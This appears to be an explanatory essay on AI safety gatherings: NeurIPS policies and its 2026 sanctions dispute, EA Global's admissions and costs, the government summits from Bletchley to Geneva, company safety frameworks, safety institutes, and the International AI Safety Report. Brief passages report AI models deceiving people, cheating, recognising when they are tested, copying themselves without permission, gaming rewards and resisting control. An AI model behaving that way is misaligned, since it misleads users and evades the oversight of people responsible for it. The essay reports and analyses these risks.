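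In April 2024, one of FAR.AI's smaller meetings brought together scientists who wanted quantitative guarantees that an AI system is safe. They produced a joint position paper on the principles of "Guaranteed Safe AI", which gives outsiders something they can check. According to *Past Events*, the scientists had reached similar ideas independently, so the workshop did not originate the approach. It plausibly helped to turn several research programmes into one that other people could join or criticise.

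### A rule for every author

Workshops reach only the people who attend them, but in 2020 NeurIPS tried requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical questions and the possible good and bad consequences for society. A researcher proposing a faster way to generate images, for example, would have to consider who might use it to make fake photographs.

The requirement was easy to satisfy. Authors whose work was very theoretical could state that they foresaw no consequences for society, and reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement. Authors also had a strong reason to say little about harms, since they were trying to persuade the same reviewers that the work was worth publishing. In 2021, NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement and moved the question of negative effects into a longer checklist that also covered topics such as reproducibility.

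A checklist takes less time than a written argument and prompts every author to consider the question, but it gives readers less to examine. The existential-risk prizes at the 2022 workshop were an attempt to encourage thoughtful written arguments, but they reached only authors who had chosen to submit to a safety workshop. Neither method could ensure that an author who identified a danger would change the research, because the project was already finished by the time the author wrote about it.

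### The NeurIPS dispute of March 2026

Large conferences provide better common ground than invitation-only meetings because researchers from rival companies and countries already attend. At the San Diego workshop before NeurIPS 2025, for example, Yisen Wang of Peking University spoke about reactivating hidden safety mechanisms in language models. This advantage suddenly looked fragile in March 2026.

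On 23 March NeurIPS, whose foundation is based in California, published a handbook for authors which said that American law required it to reject submissions from institutions under US sanctions. Earlier rules had covered a narrower set of sanctioned organisations, according to Baptista (2026) in Reuters. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reports that researchers were unsure whether people at these institutions could still review or edit papers. Two researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng, declined senior roles at the conference, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

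*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an analysis on a personal website, says that the China Computer Federation responded within four days by calling for a boycott. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology stopped accepting applications to fund travel to NeurIPS 2026. It said the money would go to Chinese conferences, or to international ones that respected Chinese scholars' rights, and that it would no longer count papers from that year's NeurIPS in its evaluations. Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, quotes the association's complaint that the policy "introduces political hegemony into academic exchanges".

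NeurIPS reversed the policy the same day. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between its foundation and its lawyers, apologised, and said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations. It also said the corrected policy matched its own past practice and that of the main professional societies in computing.

The Chinese bodies had leverage because a NeurIPS paper helps a researcher's career only if her employer and funders count it, and the association had threatened to stop counting such papers. Safety researchers who hold workshops at NeurIPS also rely on its standing, so a lasting boycott would have deprived them of much of their Chinese audience through no decision of their own.

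The apology did not remove the underlying constraint. A mid-April copy of NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook 2026* (2026) still has an entry on institutional eligibility that refers authors to US State Department guidelines. American law will therefore help decide who may submit a paper to the December 2026 conference, even though it will meet in Sydney and Paris as well as Atlanta.

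## EA Global and one-to-one meetings, 2013 to 2026

At EA Global, the main conference series of the effective altruism movement, a researcher can look people up beforehand and book half-hour meetings with them, whereas with a poster at NeurIPS she has to hope that the right person walks past. The movement also works on global poverty and animal welfare, but it has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff, and people have used its conferences to find jobs, funders and colleagues in the field.

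Effective altruists held an early summit in 2013, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a non-profit, has run EA Global since 2015. One of the first events, on a Google campus in California, had about 400 attendees, according to *How much do EAGs cost and why* (Nathan, 2023). CEA ran 24 of these conferences in the ten years from 2015. It counts more than 18,000 attendees since 2018, including people who came more than once or took part online.

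Local organisers run a second series, EAGx, with CEA's support. It began on 30 April 2016 with simultaneous events in Boston and Berkeley. *Celebrating 10 years of EAGx* (2026) counts 67 EAGx conferences in its first decade, plus 18 EA Summits, a smaller and cheaper format that CEA introduced in 2024. Together they drew over 24,500 attendees in 20 countries.

### Half-hour meetings

EA Global admits people by application and gives them access to Swapcard, an app that lists everyone attending and lets them book meetings with one another. A student who hopes to work on AI policy might use it to find someone at a think tank and arrange a half-hour conversation on Saturday morning. Many attendees spend most of the weekend in these meetings.

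New contacts are worth much more to someone just starting out than to someone with years in the field. An experienced attendee, commenting on Nathan's post, described attendance as "an act of community service", in which they spent several hours a day in one-to-ones, mostly trying to be helpful.

At EA Global, talks matter less than one-to-one meetings. CEA cut a stage from its Boston event in 2024 and spent about $55,000 less on audiovisual services than the year before. In the feedback survey, only a couple of respondents said there were too few talks and workshops.

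The meetings may not need a conference of 1,500 people. One commenter proposed using $2,000, roughly what CEA was spending on each attendee, to hire a London pub for an evening. With 100 guests, that would cost $20 each, or 1% of EA Global's cost per person, and the commenter was willing to bet that guests would get more than 1% of the benefit. Another replied that connections grow with the square of attendance. On that view, a party with a tenth of the people and a tenth of the time would produce a thousandth of the networking for a thousandth of the money, which is no better value.

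The square rule holds for possible pairs, since 100 people can form 4,950 pairs and 1,000 people can form 499,500. But a third commenter pointed out that each person has a limited number of half-hour slots. Someone with 20 slots can meet at most 20 people, whatever the size of the event. A larger event therefore gives each attendee a better choice of whom to meet, but hardly any more meetings. The better choice is useful in a field as small as AI safety, where only a few people may share an attendee's exact interest.

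### The admissions dispute of 2022

Organisers have a reason to be selective if an event's value depends on who is available to meet. In *Open EA Global* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that EA Global should admit anyone who wanted to come. He reasoned that the organisers were choosing to limit its size, since NeurIPS had 13,000 attendees and the latest EA Global had 1,500.

Alexander doubted that anyone could reliably identify promising people. In early 2020, he and the journalist Kelsey Piper advised a student group full of overachievers. In their early twenties, he was teaching English at a Japanese company that soon went bankrupt, and Piper was on leave from college and babysitting for room and board. Both would have looked like the least promising members of the group.

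Alexander also thought that a selection process would favour people who fitted the organisers' current idea of promise, and so tend to keep out new ideas. The conversation he remembered best from EA Global 2017 was with a recovering alcoholic who campaigned against social pressure to drink. Alexander was not persuaded that the campaign was the best use of charity, but the argument influenced how he approached social events.

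Selection could also deter people the organisers wanted. Alexander had stopped applying because he did not want to take a place from an eager student, and when he mentioned this to a group of five people, two said they had done the same. He also estimated the harm from rejection, using numbers he called "totally made up". He supposed that CEA turned away 1,000 people a year. If 5% of them left the movement in anger or discouragement, and another 5% left for other reasons but would have stayed after a good conference, the movement would lose 100 people a year.

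Eli Nathan, who led EA Global at CEA, replied that the conference had an admission standard but no quota, so Alexander would not displace anyone by applying. A commenter then quoted an acceptance email that asked people to tell CEA if they could not come, so that it could "give your spot to another applicant". Nathan said the template was out of date and corrected it. Someone else soon found similar wording in an email that was five days old.

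Nathan argued mainly that one-to-one conversations were the most valuable part of the event, and that complete newcomers would get more from reading about the subject first. He worried that experienced people, whom everyone else wanted to meet, would be less keen to attend an open event. Admissions also let CEA screen out people who had caused trouble before. Newcomers could go to EAGx, which was easier to get into but still rejected some applicants.

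Alexander proposed opening the conference to everyone but limiting the networking app to perhaps 1,500 people. Nathan thought that having two classes of attendee would hurt more feelings than rejection did, and said that many conversations happened by chance, outside the app. Alexander still did not see the harm. He argued that an expert on plant-based meat was already surrounded by economists, epidemiologists and AI researchers, and had to plan her meetings carefully whether or not attendance doubled.

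Alexander's argument is stronger for booked meetings, because a busy expert can decline a request from a stranger. Nathan's depends on unplanned conversations, which would be less likely to be useful in a larger and less experienced crowd. Neither had good evidence on how much of the value came from booked meetings and how much from unplanned conversations. In a survey after the 2022 San Francisco event, 53% of attendees wanted the same number of people, 34% wanted more and 14% wanted fewer, but as Nathan acknowledged, CEA had asked only those who got in. He also cited an internal report that found a real but relatively small discouraging effect on rejected applicants and described people who never applied as a greater concern.

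CEA kept EA Global selective but added easier ways into the movement, including the EA Summits and a virtual event, EA Connect, which became its largest event of any kind. In late 2024 CEA said it had "adjusted" the EA Global bar to admit people with skills the movement lacked, even if they were not yet deeply involved. In its summary of 2025, CEA said that year's record event had grown "without lowering the admissions bar". Both statements can be true if CEA now weighs skills more and commitment less, but an applicant would have trouble knowing where the bar was. In 2026, *David Solar's quick takes* described EA Global as "more accessible than people often assume".

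### Budgets and attendance after FTX

One commenter in the 2022 dispute expected EA Global to double or triple in size naturally within a year. But in November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors, and CEA now had to justify what it spent on conferences.

The 2022 San Francisco event cost $3.6 million, the most of any EA Global. CEA had already booked the venues for its first two events of 2023 before FTX failed, so the savings came slowly. The London event that year cost £1.95 million, 65% of it for catering and the venue. Nathan explained that few venues in a city can hold 1,500 people, and that most of them require clients to use their caterers and set a minimum spend, which was $540,000 for Boston. One supplier's price for renting a laptop for a week was $1,000.

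The cuts seem to have done little damage. When CEA left out dinner, attendees booked about as many meetings and reported about as many connections as before. CEA roughly halved its spending on the London venue and catering, from $1.7 million in 2023 to $800,000 in 2024, while attendance fell only from about 1,500 to 1,400. Attendees were slightly more likely to recommend EA Global in 2024 than in 2023. CEA also got better at directing travel money. According to *A reflection on EA Global London*, attendees used about 98% of the travel support it approved for London in 2025, up from 70–75% previously.

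CEA also asked attendees to pay more. They contributed about $675,000 in 2024, or 16% of costs, up from $282,000, or 4.7%, in 2023. Nathan defended the remaining subsidy by arguing that people who attend benefit others as well as themselves. In his hypothetical example, a weekend was worth $500 to an attendee but $1,000 in total once the benefit to the people she helped was included. A ticket at full cost would keep her away even when the total benefit exceeded that cost. In addition, many of the people who gain most from advice are students or unemployed.

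| Year | EA Global attendance | EAGx attendance | Cost per EA Global attendee, before ticket income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | About 400 at the Google event | Not yet founded | No figure found |
| 2022 | About 1,500 at one event | 935 at the largest event | $1,500 to $2,500, depending on the event |
| 2023 | 2,695 by mid-year | 1,641 by mid-year | About $2,000 |
| 2024 | 2,870 (2,294 different people) | 2,866 different people | About $1,600 |
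| 2025 | 2,943 different people | 3,238 different people | No yearly figure found |
| 2026 | Over 1,000 expected in San Francisco | Ten events planned | No figure found |

EA Global drew nearly as many people in the first half of 2023 (CEA, 2023) as in the whole of 2024. The budget cuts and the damage to the movement's reputation came at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the decline. CEA also heard that people it particularly wanted were not applying because they feared they would not gain enough to justify the expense. Alexander had a similar worry about scrupulous applicants, but his concerned limited places rather than money.

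Attendance recovered in 2025. CEA reports that EA Global had 28% more unique attendees than the year before, while CEA's overall spending hardly changed on a like-for-like basis. Some of the other growth rates in its review of the year do not match the counts beside them. For example, it says EAGx attendance rose by 20%, but an increase from 2,866 to 3,238 is 13%.

EA Global appears to have kept growing in 2026. By early May, the London conference had already received more applications than in 2025, and Solar expected it to be the largest EA Global yet. CEA's calendar, *Upcoming conferences*, lists a New York event for 16–18 October.

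### What a connection costs

CEA measures success mainly by the number of new connections attendees make. It defines a connection as a person whom an attendee would feel comfortable asking for a favour, such as comments on a draft blog post. CEA also asks attendees to rate the event. In 2024 they rated their likelihood of recommending it at about 8.8 out of 10 on average, and rated it about six times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done.

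CEA's figures for the three EA Global conferences of 2024 allow a rough calculation:

1. At about $1,600 for each of 2,870 attendees, the events cost about $4.6 million.
2. Attendees made about 27,000 connections, or more than nine each, at a cost of $170 per connection.
3. CEA counted about 11,500 of these as "impactful", which works out at $400 each.

Ticket income reduces the last two figures to about $140 and $325. Staff salaries and other overheads may increase them, since Nathan estimated in 2023 that such costs would add about 25% to an event's direct cost.

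A donor would probably care most about connections that still mattered months later, but CEA's update does not report how many there were. If half of the impactful connections were still useful after four months, each of those would have cost about $800. If only a tenth were, the cost would be $4,000. Even $4,000 could be a bargain if one of them led a good researcher to a job she would never have found otherwise, but it could be a waste if most led only to a friendly message.

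Even the $170 figure is uncertain. CEA has calculated its totals by multiplying attendance by the average number of connections that survey respondents report. If people who had a good weekend are more likely to fill in the survey, the total will be too high. Two people who name each other also count as two connections, so 27,000 reports could represent as few as 13,500 relationships. A sociable respondent may also count someone who barely remembers her, because she feels able to ask that person a favour.

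CEA sends another survey three or four months after each event asking about concrete results, but only about 5–10% of attendees reply. For EA Global in 2024, that would be roughly 140 to 290 people. People who found a job through the conference have more reason to reply than people whose new contacts never wrote back.

The replies are more useful as individual cases. One attendee became co-director of a national effective altruism group after someone at the London event encouraged them to apply, and estimated a 50% chance that they would have applied anyway. Another met a donor who gave about $35,000 to an animal welfare charity, and thought there was only a 5% chance that they would have met otherwise. These estimates help show what difference the event made, but they do not settle it. The donor might have given the same money to a different charity, and the national group would presumably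 have found another co-director.

Many attendees might also have met without the conference. Two AI safety researchers who first talk at EA Global may work a few streets apart in London or Berkeley and share several friends. The admissions process makes the conference's effect harder to judge, because it favours people who already act on the movement's ideas and might have done good work anyway. Researchers in some other fields have assigned introductions at random, but nobody did this with the EA Global meetings.

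Nathan agreed that he was trying to maximise roughly the number of changes of plan per dollar, adjusted for their impact, but said CEA had no measure of this and mostly tracked what was easy to count. Virtual events produced about half as many connections per person as in-person ones, at a far lower cost. If connections per dollar were all that mattered, he said, CEA might run only virtual events. He thought this would be a mistake, because people seemed much less likely to make a big career change after a virtual event.

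Herbert, who led the team behind EAGxAmsterdam in December 2025, reports 517 attendees, a cost of €387 each, and ten new connections per person. This is about €39 per connection, a fraction of the cost at EA Global. But connections made at EA Global may be more valuable, because it tries to attract more of the people who can offer a job or a grant. By early 2026, CEA had hired someone to work on evaluation, including estimates of career changes and donations. In a comment on CEA's review of 2025, he said he hoped to have "some defensible ideas on this soon".

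### AI safety at a general conference

The attendance figures cover people working on every cause, so they overstate what these events could have done for AI safety. Seven of the 14 outcomes CEA published from its 2024 events concerned AI safety or AI policy, which gives some idea of the field's importance there. A law professor and a state legislator met and began working on a bill on liability for harm from AI. One attendee became a research fellow after meeting the manager of an AI safety fellowship, and another received an offer to become chief operating officer of a small organisation that recruits people into the field. CEA chose these stories to illustrate the effects it hopes for, so they cannot show what share of attendees worked on AI.

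In 2022, Alexander suggested giving AI safety its own conference. Nathan liked the idea but said CEA did not have the capacity. A year later, a commenter on Nathan's post proposed that the AI industry help pay for such events, which would also make EA Global smaller. Another commenter objected that this would create a conflict of interest, and that companies could more safely pay for technical safety research.

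CEA tried a partial version in 2024, when it devoted its Bay Area event to global catastrophic risks, including those from AI and pandemics. It dropped the theme for 2025, partly because a large majority of attendees said they would have come to a general event anyway. However, the people most likely to object to a theme may not have attended.

CEA also runs a smaller meeting, the Summit on Existential Security, for researchers, funders and decision-makers who work on existential risk. It grew from 168 attendees in 2023 to 213 in 2024, and its recommendation score rose from 8.37 to 8.97, slightly above EA Global's. FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops compete for some of the same people. *London Alignment Workshop* (2026) records a meeting on 2 and 3 March 2026, less than three months before EA Global in the same city.

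So far this competition has not visibly hurt EA Global, which grew in 2025 while the Alignment Workshops were growing too. A general conference still suits people whose work crosses fields. For example, MIT FutureTech, which studies the economics of computing and AI, sent eight people to EA Global in London in May 2026 (MIT FutureTech, 2026). They met staff from the philanthropic adviser Longview, the World Bank, the research group Epoch and the British government's AI safety institute, among others, and few of those conversations would have fitted into a two-day technical workshop.

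The greater risk for EA Global is that it could lose the experienced people whom newcomers come to meet. Senior researchers can already see their peers at specialised workshops, and several experienced attendees told Nathan that they disliked travelling or had little to gain for themselves. For 2025, CEA planned to spend more time finding mentors and the attendees who would benefit most from meeting them.

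## Government summits and international scientific meetings, 2023 to 2026

EA Global could introduce researchers to funders, but governments had a better chance of getting companies to let outsiders test unreleased models. In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. By February 2026 other governments had hosted summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Scientists from competing countries also met separately to agree on what safety research was needed.

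### Bletchley Park, 2023

The 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park was about "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The UK government, which hosted it, wanted a shared understanding of the risks, a process for international cooperation, safety measures for companies, joint research, and examples of AI being used for good. About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

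Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in agreeing to the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and mentions problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". Eight years after FLI's cautious open letter, diplomats from rival powers could include alignment in a joint statement. However, the declaration asked little of the countries, which resolved to study the risks together, develop their own policies and meet again in 2024.

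On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU agreed with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to work together on testing the next generation of models before and after release. The tests would check for capabilities that could threaten national security, public safety or society more widely. China is not among the parties listed in the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

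Participants also discussed eight more ambitious ideas and left them for later summits. The most demanding would have required governments to presume a sufficiently capable model dangerous until its developer proved it safe. Another would have made voluntary pledges legally binding. Three others were for governments to test models during training, limit how often a model could fail, and require an infallible off-switch wherever AI ran critical infrastructure. The remaining three concerned open-source models, election interference and fair access to AI's benefits.

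### Seoul, 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, with the declared goals of safety, innovation and inclusivity. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration. The same ten countries had backed the testing plan at Bletchley. On the second day, 27 countries and the EU signed a longer ministerial statement. Chinese officials, academics and company representatives joined the discussion on AI safety, but China did not sign, and the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives no reason.

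The ministers' statement in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) is more specific than the Bletchley Declaration about what could go wrong. It names two kinds of severe risk. A model might give real help to a terrorist group seeking chemical or biological weapons. It might also escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or by copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and academics to define the point at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

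Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to assess the risks of its most capable models, set thresholds above which those risks would be intolerable, and publish a safety framework by the Paris summit explaining how it would keep risks below them. If a company could not do so, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Four more companies signed later.

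*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that a safety framework works as a set of if-then rules. The company picks a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a test of how much a model helps a novice make a pathogen. If a model reaches that score, the company's safeguards must meet a matching standard, such as one for protecting the model from theft. If the safeguards fall short, the company should pause until they meet the standard.

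### Twenty signatures and twelve frameworks

The commitments had a deadline and required a public document, so outsiders could count who had complied. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In late 2025, well after the deadline, the list showed the following.

| Status | Among the 16 who signed in May 2024 | Among the four who signed later |
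|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts IBM and Samsung as having broken their promises, which brings the total to eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, still had no published framework, and told Mistral to publish a full one.

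The summit can account for at most nine of the 12 companies' frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs, and the commitments drew on them, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that over half of the known frameworks appeared in 2025, the year of the deadline. The pledge probably prompted some of these. Pressure from customers and forthcoming laws could have had the same effect, but probably not in so many countries at once.

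The companies' frameworks were often vague. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research group SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The newness of the field only partly explains the low scores, since a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

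No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words like "severe" without specifying how to measure severity. The ministers in Seoul had wanted proposals on thresholds by February 2025, but at the end of that year the companies still lacked measurable ones. Most frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like a pause, and left unclear who would make the final decision. The scores apply only to the documents, and a company could behave better or worse than its framework requires.

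The promise to stop has fared worst. The Future of Life Institute reported in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making a pause conditional on what competitors did. The sentence they signed in Seoul contains no such exception. FLI campaigns for tighter limits on AI and is not a neutral judge, although seven outside experts did the grading. Stelling and colleagues had already noticed companies measuring their risks against those of their rivals, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. If one company relaxes a rule, the others can say that relaxing theirs adds little danger.

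### Paris, New Delhi and the missing word

The third meeting was the AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025. *From Turing to Tomorrow* records that China signed the closing text this time. The United States did not, and neither did Britain, which had started the series. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

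India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, drew heads of state, company leaders and technologists. In *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, credited the summit with showing leadership by poorer countries. DFRLab thought that a forthcoming United Nations dialogue would determine whether the summit's principles became enforceable standards.

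The Bletchley Declaration looked forward to "future international AI Safety Summits", but none of the later hosts used that title. Judging by Vance's speech, the United States seems to have lost interest in catastrophic risks once the initial alarm had passed. The change was less abrupt for other countries, because the participants had never agreed on what "safety" covered. At Bletchley, many wanted bias, false information and crime addressed as urgently as frontier risks. Others pointed out that AI would greatly affect developing countries with little access to the technology, and a government with no leading AI company has good reason to seek access before limits.

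Supporters of the companies' safety commitments also had different priorities. In the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Aidan Gomez of Cohere welcomed the industry's growing attention to misinformation, data security, bias and "keeping humans in the loop", which he called the most pressing concerns. METR founder Beth Barnes welcomed the same commitments because she wanted governments and companies to agree on the "red lines" beyond which AI development would be unacceptably dangerous to the public. Both could support a pledge on safety because the word covered both agendas. Dropping "safety" from the summit title made room for more subjects, but it also meant the title no longer obliged hosts to discuss the risks Barnes had in mind.

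The next summit also has a plain title, "Geneva AI Summit". Katharina Frey, an adviser at the Swiss foreign ministry, told ThePrint (2026) that the name suited her country's neutrality. The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. Its two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will help shape the programme and recruit participants. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups can take part in preparatory events in the months before the summit.

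The Swiss expect to spend about 6 million francs on the 2027 summit and say they will not let sponsors exert undue influence (Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*). They also want something more durable than another declaration. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) paraphrases Albert Rosti, a member of the Swiss government, as speaking of setting up "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue. So far each host has been free to change the summit's focus. A permanent process could help countries continue unfinished work, such as the thresholds promised in Seoul, when a new host has other interests.

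### The safety institutes

At the Bletchley summit, Britain launched what it called the world's first AI Safety Institute, a public body to test advanced models and do its own research. Its first task was to prepare tests for the models due in 2024. In Seoul, the ten countries and the EU agreed to form an international network of such institutes. Members would share information about models, create tests together and try to make their methods compatible, so that countries could interpret each other's results.

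The Bletchley agreement gave institutes no right to test unreleased models, so they could do so only with the developer's permission. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed to give the British institute access before release had yet to do so. When Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, the government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

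The institutes continued under new names after the summits moved away from safety. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute still works on problems from the safety field, and one of its researchers presented the study of monitoring untrusted models at the San Diego Alignment Workshop. It also recruited from the field. David Krueger, who had helped organise the alignment workshop at NeurIPS in 2017, was a founding research director.

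This is the most substantial lasting result of the summits, since a public body still has staff and a budget after a summit ends. Britain might well have set one up anyway, but the summit gave it a launch date and an audience of governments that it could invite to copy the idea.

### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley also backed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio to chair the writing group, and the countries would nominate an advisory panel. The arrangement resembles that of the UN's climate reports, in which scientists summarise the evidence and governments decide how to respond.

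An interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out before the Seoul summit, where ministers resolved to support further editions. The first full report followed in January 2025. AI was changing too quickly for an annual report to keep up, so the team added shorter updates that October and November.

About 100 experts contributed to the 220-page *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview published on the day the report launched, summarises its findings. Some models had shown early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of their situation, all theoretical concerns a year before. Progress in science had increased the threat of new biological weapons, and attackers were using AI in real cyberattacks. Testing had become harder because models increasingly recognised when somebody was studying them.

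The report makes no policy recommendations, which helps explain why it has continued while the summits changed their names and signatories. A government can accept a summary of evidence without agreeing to do anything. The lack of recommendations also makes the report's effects hard to trace. Bengio hoped it would start serious conversations among policymakers, but outsiders can't count these. The report does let governments see how earlier promises turned out. According to the November 2025 update, companies had kept voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarks and worst on protecting their models from theft.

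### The scientists' meetings

Researchers also met independently of government summits. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Chinese and Western scientists, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) holds its own conferences. Such meetings can include people whose governments would not join the same testing group.

The Singapore Conference on AI is the clearest example of a scientific meeting that set out to produce an agreed text. In April 2025, more than 100 experts from 11 countries met there to agree on priorities for technical safety research. Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark were among the editors of the text, the Singapore Consensus. Contributors came from Tsinghua University in Beijing as well as from Berkeley and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* (2025).

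The text covers only general-purpose AI and divides the research into three areas.

- **Risk assessment** means finding out how dangerous a system is. The experts wanted a "metrology" of AI risk, with measurements precise and repeatable enough to support a clear threshold. They also wanted more "uplift studies", which test whether people with bad intentions achieve more with an AI system than without it.
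- **Building trustworthy systems** has three steps: specifying what the system should do, designing it to do that, and checking that it does. A small mistake in the specification can lead a system to game its reward or deceive its users. One proposed safeguard is to build systems with narrower abilities, or systems that do not act as agents at all.
- **Control after deployment** includes monitoring, off-switches and emergency plans. For systems that might resist control, the experts proposed research on getting AI systems to debate one another so that a human can judge their work, and on keeping a system willing to accept correction.

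Much of this resembled the research priorities that Russell and Tegmark helped draft in 2015. The emphasis on measurement was newer, and it bears on the weakness of the company frameworks, because a company cannot pause at a threshold that nobody knows how to measure.

The experts also described an "evidence dilemma". If governments wait for firm proof of a danger, it may be too late to control it, but if they act early, they may impose useless or harmful rules. The experts recommended methods used in nuclear safety and aviation to reason about accidents that have not happened yet, such as working through scenarios and estimating the probability of each step.

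The Singapore Consensus deliberately leaves out political questions. That made it easier for Chinese and American researchers to put their names to the same document, since neither had to take a position on export controls or on whose laws should apply. But technical and political questions are hard to separate. The document argues that competing companies have a shared interest in setting risk thresholds together, and that a test showing that a system helps with cyberattacks could trigger countermeasures. Designing the test is a technical matter, but someone with authority must decide what the countermeasures are and who pays for them, and the scientists in Singapore had no such authority. A list of research priorities also needs funding. FLI had $10 million from Musk to spend on its list in 2015, whereas the Singapore Consensus is advice to people who control other budgets.

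### Coordination without obligation

Shortly before the New Delhi summit, Bengio told Transformer that he did not expect it to produce a treaty, but that "international coordination can be informal" and events like this one helped it along. He has an obvious interest in the summits, which created the report he chairs. But he also said, when the companies signed their commitments in Seoul, that regulation would obviously have to accompany them. In 2026 he still thought that countries would see an international agreement as being in their own interest, as they had with nuclear weapons.

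A sceptic would say that the summits take up ministers' and researchers' attention without constraining anyone. There is plenty of evidence for this view. Developers were slow to give the British institute access to their models, four leading companies retreated from the promise to pause, and the boldest ideas from Bletchley passed to later summits whose hosts had other priorities. A government under pressure to regulate can also point to a declaration as proof that it is acting. It is harder to show that the effort would have gone into anything better, since ministers who stayed away would not necessarily have worked on legislation instead.

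Bengio's claim is strongest where a summit asked for something specific by a set date. Ben Garfinkel, who directs the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicted in 2024 that the Seoul commitments would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. They did, because the companies had said publicly what they would produce, so METR could list those with no framework and SaferAI could score the rest. The claim is weaker for relations between the West and China. China signed at Bletchley and Paris and took part in Seoul, but practical work on testing began among the United States and its partners.

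Lawmakers have since given the frameworks some of the legal force that participants had asked for at Bletchley. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework meeting set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Without the Seoul summit, legislators would have had far fewer examples to work from, though they could still have found the idea because three companies already had frameworks. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what counts as a violation in California. The fines give companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because a company that has written only that it "may consider" a pause does not break its promise by continuing.

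## Arguments for and against closed, invitation-only meetings

The British government chose who attended the Bletchley Park summit, as FLI had for its conferences in Puerto Rico and at Asilomar. Organisers argue that people speak more frankly when nobody will quote them, that rivals need somewhere private to start trusting one another, that a small group can agree on a text in days, and that few people understand the technology well. Critics object that agreement among hand-picked guests proves little, that the people AI affects have no say, that companies help to write their own rules, and that nobody can hold speakers to what they said in private.

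The two sides often argue about different things because organisers make two separate decisions: whom to admit and how much to reveal. A good reason to keep the guest list short may not be a reason to exclude reporters.

### What a vote in the room is worth

Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures programme, raised the concern that the groups at a meeting of her own might not be representative. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, quotes her as saying that it is one thing to put civil society groups in a room and "think something's representative", but that organisers then have to check the result with "real people".

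Suppose a research community has 2,000 members, evenly split on whether governments should license advanced AI. A hundred of them attend a conference, and supporters of licensing are nine times as likely as opponents to be there. The attendees are then 90 supporters and 10 opponents. A vote at the conference would show 90% support for licensing, although half the community opposes it and nobody has changed their mind.

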